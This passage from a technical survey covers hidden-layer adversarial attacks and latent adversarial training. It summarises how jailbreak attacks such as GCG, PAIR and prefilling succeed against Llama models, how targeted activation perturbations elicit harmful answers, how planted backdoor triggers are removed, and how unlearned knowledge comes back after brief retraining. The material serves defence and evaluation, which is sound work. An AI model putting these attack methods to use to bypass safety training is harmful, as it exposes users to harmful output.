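$$\eta\,Jn,\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|\eta\,Jn\|_2\le\eta\,\|J\|_2\,\|n\|_2 .$$

Here ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which the decoder's Jacobian can stretch a vector. The bound applies only if η is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and the tester can compute it only if they know ‖J‖₂. The noise vector n is also long, with a length of about 64 for 4,096 entries, so the code moves by about 3.2.

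The bound also omits the reconstruction error. The full difference from the original is

$$x'-x=\big[\mathrm{Dec}(u+\eta n)-\mathrm{Dec}(u)\big]+\big[\mathrm{Dec}(u)-x\big],$$

and the bound covers only the first bracket. The second stays the same however small η is. Once the pixel updates begin, only the separate limit of 0.05 per pixel value still applies.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes AudioShield, a system that protects conversations from automatic transcription. It adds one fixed perturbation to the code of any recording and decodes the result with the speech model VITS. No entry of the perturbation may exceed τ = 0.5. With one such perturbation, four commercial speech recognisers got at least half of the characters wrong in 78% to 91% of the recordings.

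Their theorem assumes that the deterministic part of the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most a. For two independent codes u₁ and u₂, it states that

$$P\big(\|\mathrm{Dec}(u_1)-\mathrm{Dec}(u_2)\|_\infty\le r\big)\;\ge\;1-\min\!\Big(1,\frac{a^2\tau}{r^2}\Big).$$

At τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is zero until r exceeds 0.71a, so the theorem gives no guarantee for smaller values of r. To guarantee with 90% probability that no point of the waveform moves by more than 0.1, the decoder would need an a below 0.045. With a = 1, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability only that no point moves by more than 2.24, but a waveform that ranges from −1 to 1 can't change by more than 2.

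Two of the theorem's conditions also fit the attack poorly. The original and perturbed codes are not independent, because they differ by a fixed vector. The bound also depends on the scale of the codes. Making them 10 times larger without changing the sounds shrinks a²τ/r² to a tenth, so the formula can only hold for codes on some fixed scale.

The listening tests are better evidence than the theorem. Forty-nine listeners rated the decoder's protected recordings 2.91 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.16 to 1.56 for three methods that add noise to the waveform. The protected recordings scored 2.45 on an automatic quality measure, well below the 3.99 for untouched speech, and raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered their score to 1.72.

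### The data manifold and the true label

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold. Adding pixel noise to an image usually moves it off the surface. A common argument for decoders is that they keep the adversarial image on it. If so, a decoder attack would find errors on inputs that could plausibly occur.

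The argument holds only as far as the decoder has learned the surface. Yüksel and colleagues say that larger code changes add plausible images as long as the learned code space approximates the manifold well. Their evidence that it does is indirect but fairly good. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the activation statistics of two sets of images, was 3.65 between their attacked images and the CIFAR-10 training set, against 23.61 for PGD. Training on the attacked images with their original labels also raised test accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%, which would be surprising if many of those labels had become wrong.

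The Latent Transfer Attack is much weaker evidence for the claim, although Shaar and colleagues describe its perturbations as aligned with the image manifold. Its pictures had an FID of 96.9, compared with 34.6 for plain reconstructions, and participants recognised most of them as modified. The search also needs repeated smoothing to suppress artefacts that build up in the code. A decoder produces sensible pictures from codes like those it was trained on, but an optimiser can reach codes that no natural picture has. Perturbing an intermediate decoder layer or finishing the search in pixels makes it even easier to leave the manifold.

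Staying on the manifold doesn't preserve the label either, because the manifold contains every class and paths between them. In the toy example, suppose people would also draw the line between A and B at u = 0.75. The attack can then change the classifier's prediction for any input in class A, but the classifier still labels every decoded input correctly. A gradient search might even favour such changes, because altering the object itself is often an efficient way to change a good classifier's prediction.

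The attack of Creswell and colleagues on intercepted codes shows how easily this happens. They look for a single vector Δu that changes the label of almost any face when the attacker adds it to the code, by minimising

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(1-y,\;C(\mathrm{Dec}(u+\Delta u))\big)+\|\Delta u\|_p,\qquad p=1\text{ or }2,$$

where C is a classifier for smiles, y is the true label (0 or 1) and BCE is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. Adding Δu moves faces in one direction, and subtracting it moves them in the other. The decoded faces really do start or stop smiling, and neither penalty prevents it.

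The two penalties differ mainly in how noticeable the tampering is in the code. As expected, the L1 penalty gave a vector with fewer large entries, but a few large changes can be easier to detect than many small ones. If the entries of a clean code follow a standard normal distribution, 99.5% of them lie within 2.807 of zero. Adding 1 to an entry puts it outside that range about 4% of the time, and adding 5 does so 98% of the time. By this criterion, Creswell and colleagues judge that only some of the attacks with the L2 penalty would probably escape notice, though a code change that is small by this measure can still reverse the label.

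Choosing the target class carefully reduces the problem. Čermák and Adam ran only targeted attacks on photographs because an untargeted attack, which can result in any wrong class, might turn one breed of dog into another. If the classifier answers "broccoli" and the picture still shows a dog, even a non-expert can see the error.

For other targets, someone has to check the labels. The participants in the study by Shaar and colleagues judged whether a picture looked modified, but their answers don't establish which class it shows. A tester can ask people to name the class of each decoded picture without seeing the original, and count the network's answer as an error only when they still choose the original class. The set should include unperturbed reconstructions, because the autoencoder may lose fine details that separate similar classes when it compresses the picture.

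## Training a model against hidden-layer perturbations

A tester who finds a free perturbation still has to find an input that causes the same failure. Someone who trains a model can skip that search. Training only needs perturbations that make the model more robust, and the trainer can check afterwards, with ordinary input attacks, whether they did. Latent adversarial training (LAT) therefore usually solves

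$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights. For each batch, an attack finds δ while the weights stay fixed, and then a training step changes the weights to lower the loss with δ in place. Matching each δ to an input would add another search, through h, for every example in every batch.

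The small example shows why the check on inputs matters. The upper part g computes the score z₁ + z₂ − 1.5, and at the activations (1, 1, 2) a free perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.207 and flips the class. Training could replace g with

$$s=\tfrac13 z_1+\tfrac13 z_2+\tfrac23 z_3-1.5 .$$

Since h always makes z₃ equal to z₁ + z₂, the new g gives every input the same score as before. But the gradient of g now has length 0.816 instead of 1.414, so the best free perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the score only to 0.092, and the class stays A. The network is still exactly as easy to fool through its input, even though its hidden layer now withstands the attack. Greater robustness in the hidden layer is therefore not, by itself, evidence of greater robustness to input attacks.

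### Dropping the requirement that an input exist

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, derive this kind of training from an attack that does require an input. They start from the LPIPS-bounded attack, which may change an image freely as long as its activations stay close to the original's. If a single layer of the trained network measures the distance, and we leave out the normalisation, the attack is

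$$\max_{\mu}\;L\big(g(h(x+\mu)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|h(x+\mu)-h(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The next step gives the change in activations a name of its own, δ = h(x + μ) − h(x). Such an extra variable is called a slack variable. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, but then h(x) + δ would not equal h(x + μ).) The problem becomes

$$\max_{\mu,\,\delta}\;L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad \delta=h(x+\mu)-h(x).$$

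So far nothing has changed except the notation. The last condition says that δ must be realisable, and it is the only place where μ still appears. Dropping it leaves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),y\big),$$

which is the free attack inside the LAT objective. Since free perturbations include all the realisable ones, a low loss here guarantees a low loss on the original problem, but only at the true maximum, and in practice the method takes a single gradient step.

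LPIPS normally combines several layers, limiting the weighted sum of their squared changes to ε². Kireev and colleagues relax this as well, by giving each layer its own limit. If each of six layers can use the whole budget, the combined distance can reach √6, or about 2.4, times ε. They also discard the published LPIPS weights, which were learned for a different network, and set the limits by the rule based on width and depth described earlier. One training step then goes as follows:

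1. Run the clean images through the network and backpropagate once, keeping the gradient at the input, after the first convolution and after each of the four groups of residual blocks.
2. At each of these places, set δ to the gradient, rescaled to that layer's limit.
3. Run the images again, adding each δ as the computation reaches its layer, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

A later layer's activations can move further than its nominal limit, because the layer is affected by earlier perturbations as well as its own.

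### What the relaxation gains and gives up

Kireev and colleagues wanted accuracy on ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog, noise and JPEG compression, not resistance to an attacker. They trained networks of the same type on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each network on 15 corruptions at five strengths. "Fast perceptual" is the training method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which searches for real images.

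| Training | Time | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 hours | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| L2 adversarial | 1.3 hours | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Fast perceptual | 9.4 hours | 93.4% | 80.6% |
| Relaxed perceptual | 1.8 hours | 93.1% | 84.1% |

The relaxed method took less than a fifth as long as fast perceptual training. Part of the time difference comes from taking one attack step instead of ten. The relaxation makes a single step more practical because the best first step is simply to follow the gradient up to the limit, whereas the best step under LPIPS is hard to compute.

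Most of the improvement over normal training came from ordinary L2 perturbations of the input. Perturbing hidden layers as well added 0.7 points. Over three random seeds, the relaxed method averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the difference is probably real but small. On 100 ImageNet classes, normal training gave 47.5% on corrupted images, L2 training 48.4% and the relaxed method 48.8%. The method helped more when combined with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. It raised AugMix's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 86.6% to 88.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

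The maximum size of the perturbation matters more than the choice between these methods. With L∞ perturbations of the input, training at 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images. Training at 8/255, the usual limit in robustness research, gave 73.8%, slightly less than normal training.

The relaxation loses the link to what people see, since a free perturbation may not correspond to any image. The trained network still did well against real images produced by the Lagrangian attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, with higher accuracy than the networks with L2 or fast perceptual training. The budgets for all three were tuned for corruptions, so the comparison doesn't show which method gives the most adversarial robustness when tuned for it.

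### Attacking the input and a hidden layer together

Kumari and colleagues had introduced a different version in 2019. They start from a classifier that has already had adversarial training on its inputs and fine-tune it for a few more epochs (passes through the training data). For each batch, they

1. run PGD on the images and compute the loss on the attacked images;
2. set the hidden-layer budget from how far that attack moved the activations;
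3. run PGD on the clean images' activations within this budget and compute a second loss;
4. update the weights on ω times the first loss plus 1 − ω times the second.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, ω = 0.2 worked best, which gives the hidden-layer loss 80% of the weight in this formula. Recomputing the budget for each batch prevents h from weakening the attack by producing larger activations.

The table compares LAT with two controls. One continued the ordinary adversarial training, and the other added Gaussian noise to the hidden layer instead of an attack. The first three numeric columns give accuracy under PGD on the input, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

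| Dataset | More input training | Gaussian noise | LAT | Clean, more input training | Clean, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

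The test attacks the input, so the improvement isn't empty like the one in the small example. The extra epochs and the disturbance of the layer in arbitrary directions are also unlikely to explain it, because neither control produced it. The noise control would be more convincing if the paper reported how large the noise was relative to the attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the gain of 4.5 points came with a loss of 2 points on clean images.

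These results are for the best layer on each dataset, but the choice of layer explains little of the gain on CIFAR-10. Picking one of four layers at random at each step gave 53.50%. The strength of the hidden-layer attack mattered much more, since replacing PGD with a single gradient step gave only 48.83%. PGD was the standard test in 2019, and the next section covers the model's results against stronger attacks.

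### Hidden layers as a remedy for cheap training

A single attack step can be enough for adversarial training if the trainer perturbs the right layers. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee address a failure of training with one-step input attacks. Such training is fast, but the network often loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks within one epoch, while still resisting the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

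A one-step attack is only accurate if the loss is nearly linear around the input. Park and Lee add sign steps at hidden layers to keep it so. If layer k moves by η_k in the direction of the sign of its gradient, the loss becomes, to first order,

$$L+\sum_k\eta_k\,\big\|\nabla_{h_k(x)}L\big\|_1 ,$$

because multiplying each entry of a vector by its own sign and adding up the results gives the L1 norm. Training on the perturbed activations therefore penalises large gradients at every perturbed layer. The backward pass that computes the input gradient has to compute the hidden-layer gradients anyway, so the method costs hardly any extra time.

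On CIFAR-10, one-step adversarial training that perturbed only the inputs took 100.5 minutes and ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding perturbations at two early hidden layers took 104.6 minutes and gave 44.62%. Training with seven-step PGD gave 48.65% but took 383.2 minutes. The hidden-layer method reached about nine tenths of PGD's robust accuracy in about a quarter of the time, and its accuracy on clean images was about one percentage point higher (85.91% against 84.86%).

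Whether the training worked depended on which layers were perturbed. When Park and Lee perturbed the input and two later groups of layers instead of two early ones, accuracy under attack was again 0.00%. Perturbing all four groups gave 43.58%. Kumari and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result by perturbing a fairly deep layer, but their training also included multi-step attacks on the input, which prevent the collapse on their own. Perturbing late layers can add robustness to a network whose early layers are already well trained, but it doesn't seem to protect the early layers.

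### Pulling distributions of activations together

A defender can also compare the whole distribution of clean activations with that of perturbed ones. In *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) perturb the images so that the activations in the last hidden layer differ as much as possible from the clean ones. They then train the classifier to bring the two distributions together and to classify the perturbed images correctly.

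They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they estimate by training a second network, the discriminator D, to tell perturbed activations from clean ones. If P is the distribution of perturbed activations and Q that of clean ones, then for any discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1,

$$2D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)\;\ge\;2\ln2+\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ln D\big]+\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln(1-D)\big],$$

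with equality for the best possible D. A discriminator that can do no better than guessing outputs 0.5 everywhere, which makes the right-hand side zero.

The estimate is only a lower bound on the true divergence, so a low estimate does not guarantee that the divergence is low. The classifier can lower the estimate by confusing this particular discriminator while the true divergence stays high. Even a true divergence of zero would not protect individual images, because an attack that swapped the activations of cats and dogs would leave the overall distribution unchanged, so the classification loss has to rule out such swaps.

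Qian and colleagues report 70.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for ordinary adversarial training. But their system also changes each image before classifying it, using the discriminator to push the image's activations towards the clean distribution. The 70.49% therefore reflects both the training and this extra step, and can't be compared directly with results from methods that only change the weights.

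### From images to language models

Skipping the input search also makes attacks on language models faster, because an attack on text has to choose among discrete tokens, while an attack on activations can follow the gradient.

Casper and colleagues tested LAT against backdoors and types of attack not used in training. In each experiment, they planted several backdoors in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial perturbations to the input (or word embeddings, for text), adversarial perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations to a hidden layer. They varied the limit on perturbation size and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between ordinary performance and robustness.

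For an ImageNet classifier, LAT gave the best trade-offs throughout. Training on perturbed inputs often made the classifier worse against 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. For a text classifier, LAT's advantage over perturbing the embeddings was small, about 1% in the summary measure, and random perturbations sometimes did as well.

The results for text generation were mixed. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT perturbed layer 4 of 32. It removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations did when fine-tuning used one dataset, and worse when it used another. With some settings, each of the three methods strengthened a backdoor. Casper and colleagues also found that LAT was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more work to configure.

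### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

Those experiments used untargeted attacks, which only push the model away from the right answer. A classifier with two classes has only one wrong answer, but a language model has countless wrong answers, most of them harmless nonsense.

Suppose a model should refuse a request, and its possible responses are a refusal, a harmful answer and gibberish. One perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, and another gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. An untargeted attack maximises −ln P(refusal), which is 2.30 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so it selects the first, which usually produces gibberish. A targeted attack minimises −ln P(harmful answer), which is 3.00 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so it selects the second, which usually produces the harmful answer.

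Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train against targeted perturbations. Each training example has a request, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attack minimises

$$-\log P(r\mid z+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid z+\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,$$

and the model then minimises the same loss with the two answers exchanged:

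$$-\log P(c\mid z+\delta)-\log\big(1-P(r\mid z+\delta)\big).$$

They perturbed only the positions of the request, because the attack and the model train on different answers. They found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the refusal experiments), each with its own L2 budget, usually worked better than perturbing one. They chose the budget size by trying several values, as Casper and colleagues had done, so neither study offers a principle for setting it.

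In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions before limiting the size of the perturbation δ. This allowed δ to be larger in directions where the activations normally vary more. The training then changed the targeted behaviour less but also did less damage to general ability. They also changed which weights they trained, so the effect of the rescaling alone is unclear.

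### A divergence term that protects usefulness

A model can learn to resist these attacks by refusing everything. To prevent that, Sheshadri and colleagues add a second loss on ordinary, harmless conversations. In one version it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where θ* are the weights of a frozen copy of the model from before the training. If the frozen copy answers a harmless question with probability 0.95 and refuses with probability 0.05, and the trained model has come to do the reverse, the penalty is 2.65. If the two still agree, it is zero.

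This term resembles the similarity penalties discussed earlier, but it compares two versions of the model on the same input, whereas a similarity penalty compares clean and perturbed values in one model. It contains no δ because the trainer computes it on harmless text with no attack present. Giving it more weight keeps the model closer to its old behaviour on harmless text but doesn't change the maximum size of the attack, which is set only by the limit ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

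The alternative is ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless conversations, which teaches the model to imitate the dataset's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL version generally worked better. They suggest that it helps most when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own.

### Robustness and usefulness in Llama 3

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-instruct. The middle column is for ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and the last column is for the same training with attacks on the embeddings and on the four hidden layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers. The bottom rows give the success rates of five automated attacks, where lower is better.

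| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR (automatic rewording) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (control of the reply's opening) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
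| GCG (token search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The added attacks cut every success rate at least in half compared with refusal training alone. They lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and the other two measures of usefulness by very little. They also increased the number of passes through the network during training ninefold.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attacking the hidden layers, because the model in the last column, unlike the one in the middle column, was also trained against embedding attacks. Those alone might account for much of the gain. An untargeted version reduced general performance less and resisted most of the attacks about as well or slightly worse, but it was much weaker against prefilling and GCG.

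The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 8.9% under the grader used for these figures and 54.0% under another automatic grader. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the training methods ranked similarly under both graders, so the comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the rates.

### Whether robustness carries over to real text

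No theorem guarantees that a model that withstands continuous perturbations will also withstand adversarial text. At the embedding layer, small perturbations never reach another token, as the section on matching showed. At deeper layers, changing the text may move the activations much further than ε. Adding tokens to the end of a request, in a model that reads from left to right, creates new positions and leaves the activations at all earlier positions unchanged, so a limit on how far the existing activations may move does not limit the effect of the new ones.

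In experiments, robustness to perturbations carries over to text attacks better than this suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama-2-7B-chat. R2D2 trains on adversarial text that it finds with GCG, while the other method perturbs only the embeddings. The table shows the success rates of text attacks on both models.

| Attack | Original model | R2D2 (real tokens) | Embedding perturbations |
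|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.8% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| PAIR | 17.7% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Training on real tokens protected better against GCG, the attack used in that training. Training on continuous perturbations did better in the other three rows, though with the second grader the two methods were almost equal against PAIR (18.0% and 17.7%). Both methods included refusal training, which accounts for part of the drop from the original model.

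Sheshadri and colleagues counted 6,558 times as many passes for R2D2 as for refusal training, and 9 times as many for the embedding method. The factor stayed at 9 when they added LAT at the hidden layers, and the resulting model did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one of their measures. The gap in GPU time was smaller, about 36-fold, but still large enough to explain why developers would accept perturbations that match no text.

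Backdoors are a harder test, because the trigger is a specific piece of text that the defender doesn't know. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and fine-tuned them on preferences between harmless and harmful answers, with and without targeted perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A separate model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones. For one of the five models, the average score with the trigger present was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.78 after fine-tuning with the perturbations (LAT). Without the trigger, the LAT model scored 3.92.

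The removal was less complete in another model, which scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it, still far above the −4.34 from ordinary fine-tuning. LAT lowered MMLU scores by less than one point. The training text contained none of the triggers, so the protection must have carried over from free perturbations to real inputs. The defender had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour was, since the targeted attack needs examples of it. The untargeted training of Casper and colleagues needed no such examples but gave inconsistent results on backdoors, as described above.

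### Suppressed or removed

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the parts of a network that produce unwanted behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends only to suppress them. To test this, they trained the language model Zephyr-7B to unlearn potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained it up to 20 times on a single batch of two examples from the material it had unlearned.

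Without LAT, this brief retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. For RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for unwanted topics towards a random vector, accuracy on the biology questions after retraining was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it. The original model scored 62.5%, and guessing would give 25%. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but two examples still brought much of it back, which suggests that the training had not erased it.

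The steering experiment by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, because steering usually overcame a model with latent adversarial training (LAT) that their simple text attack could not. LAT covers perturbations of limited size at chosen layers and positions, and steering can go beyond those limits. A developer who only offers access through text can reasonably treat the results above as evidence of added protection, but one who releases the weights can't, because anyone could train the model further. All the language models in these experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a developer of a much larger model would have to repeat the measurements before relying on them.

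## Checking and reporting a hidden-layer test

The robustness figures in the previous section depend on the attacks used to measure them. A model that withstands a weak attack may fail against a stronger one, and an attack may look strong only because it changes the input more than other attacks do. The table lists seven checks for such mistakes, in the order a tester can run them.

| Check | Mistake it catches | How the mistake shows |
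|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the final input through the unmodified network from the start | Counting a failure of the upper part g as a failure of the whole network f | Success drops once δ is gone and only the new input remains |
| 2. Report the distance between intended and achieved activations | Crediting δ with an error that another part of the input change caused | The answer changes although the input reproduces little of δ |
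| 3. Run the clean reconstruction, if the attack uses a decoder | Crediting the attack with the decoder's errors | The classifier is wrong before the attack begins |
| 4. Try random perturbations of equal size | Mistaking sensitivity to any change for a weakness in one direction | Random changes succeed nearly as often |
| 5. Run a strong input attack at equal distance | Overstating the model's robustness or the new attack's strength | The input attack breaks images that the test had counted as robust |
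| 6. Vary λ and the budget | Drawing a general conclusion from one favourable setting | The ranking of models or attacks changes along the curve |
| 7. Ask people to name the class | Counting a correct answer as an error | People agree with the classifier's new answer |

### From the edited layer to a real input

Testers usually edit a hidden layer with a hook, and if they forget to remove it, it keeps adding δ when they run the new input. To rule this out, they can save the input in its final file format and run it through a fresh copy of the network. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) attaches extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers to guide an attack, but runs the finished images through the original network alone.

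The distance left between the intended and achieved activations is easiest to interpret when divided by the length of δ. A ratio of 0 means an exact match, and 1 means the activations are no closer to the target than at the start. Reporting this ratio separately for successful and failed attempts helps, because if the two are about equal, reproducing δ is probably not what changed the answers.

A decoder can hide a classifier's errors or cause new ones. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) measured classifiers' accuracy on reconstructed pictures before any attack. On face photographs, one classifier scored 97.5% on the originals and 98.4% on the reconstructions. One likely reason for the rise is that each class had its own autoencoder, so the reconstruction step used the correct label. On photographs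 of bedrooms and churches, the accuracy of a classifier trained in the same way fell from 98.0% to 96.8%. A tester should attack only pictures that the classifier gets right both before and after reconstruction.

The same study shows that random changes may have little effect. On one picture that was hard for a classifier, random changes to the code left 82.5% of its answers correct, even though these changes were more than four times as long as the average change that a gradient search needed to fool that classifier.

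### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many poor evaluations to three faults in how researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). One is a fixed step size, with which the loss often stops rising after a few steps, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point found.

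Another fault is a loss whose gradient vanishes. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 4, and the first class is correct. The softmax gives that class a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its score is −0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it lowers the second class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change the perturbation.

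Croce and Hein avoid this with a ratio of score differences,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{k\ne y}s_k}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

where s_y is the correct class's score and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example it is −2/6, or −0.33, both before and after the multiplication.

The remaining fault is relying on a single kind of attack. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For 48 of 49 models from published papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

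Square Attack can also help to show whether a defence's gradients are misleading. It searches randomly, so it should normally be weaker than an attack that follows the gradient. When it is stronger, this suggests that the gradients are misleading. Against one defence, it reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.34%.

All three faults can also affect the searches for δ and for a matching input. A failed hidden-layer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until the tester has tried other step sizes, another loss and several starting points.

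### Latent adversarial training under AutoAttack

Kumari and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 classifier with latent adversarial training kept 53.04% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.12%, so about 390 of the 10,000 test images seemed robust under PGD but were not. One component of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, caused almost the whole drop, lowering accuracy to 49.15% by itself.

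Most of the advantage over ordinary adversarial training remained under AutoAttack. The standard adversarially trained model's accuracy also fell, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the gap between the two models shrank only from 6.0 points to 5.1. Croce and Hein did not test the control that Kumari and colleagues had trained for the same number of extra epochs. But those epochs had not improved accuracy under PGD, so they probably don't explain the remaining gap.

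For many other models, a tester can look up such figures in RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* notes that RobustBench has no normally trained models for comparison, so a report should add such a model's accuracy on clean images.

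AutoAttack can overstate robustness too. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) leaves out models that run an optimisation before they answer, because standard attacks may measure their robustness inaccurately. The system of Qian and colleagues adjusts each image before answering, so its high AutoAttack result should be confirmed with an attack designed to account for that adjustment.

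### What LAFEAT found

The attack of Yu and colleagues uses hidden layers to find ordinary input perturbations:

1. Freeze the network and train a small linear classifier on the activations of each block of layers.
2. Choose one block and combine its classifier's scores with the network's own.
3. Change the pixels, within the input budget, to raise the loss on the combined scores.
4. Drop the hidden-layer part whenever that classifier is already wrong, so that the search concentrates on the network's real output.
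5. Repeat with other weights until the original network fails.

The combined scores are

$$s=(1-\beta)\,\frac{s_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{out}}}+\beta\,\frac{s_{\text{hid}}}{m_{\text{hid}}},$$

where each m is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Dividing by the lead keeps the gradient from vanishing. The best β differed between defences, so the attack has to try several.

The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under three attacks, with a budget of about 8/255.

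| Defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |

Manifold regularisation has almost no robustness, but testing it only with PGD would make it look far more robust than TRADES. But AutoAttack, which doesn't use hidden layers, had already found most of the failures. On the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues tested, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did.

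LAFEAT also differs from PGD in its loss and step sizes, so even these gains may not all come from the hidden layers. Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT with and without the hidden layers on a network with ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy was 47.06% under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the hidden layers, and 41.05% under the full attack. On this network, the hidden layers contributed only 0.16 points of the attack's 6-point improvement over PGD.

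In a comparison over 14 defences, adding hidden layers to an attack lowered accuracy more than any of the other three changes did, probably because several of those defences give PGD misleading gradients at the output and the hidden layers offer another way to find adversarial inputs. Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop treating a network as a single function. Their results support using hidden layers to guide an attack, particularly when the output gradient is unreliable, but evaluators still need to compare the result with a strong input attack.

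### Equal distance depends on where one measures it

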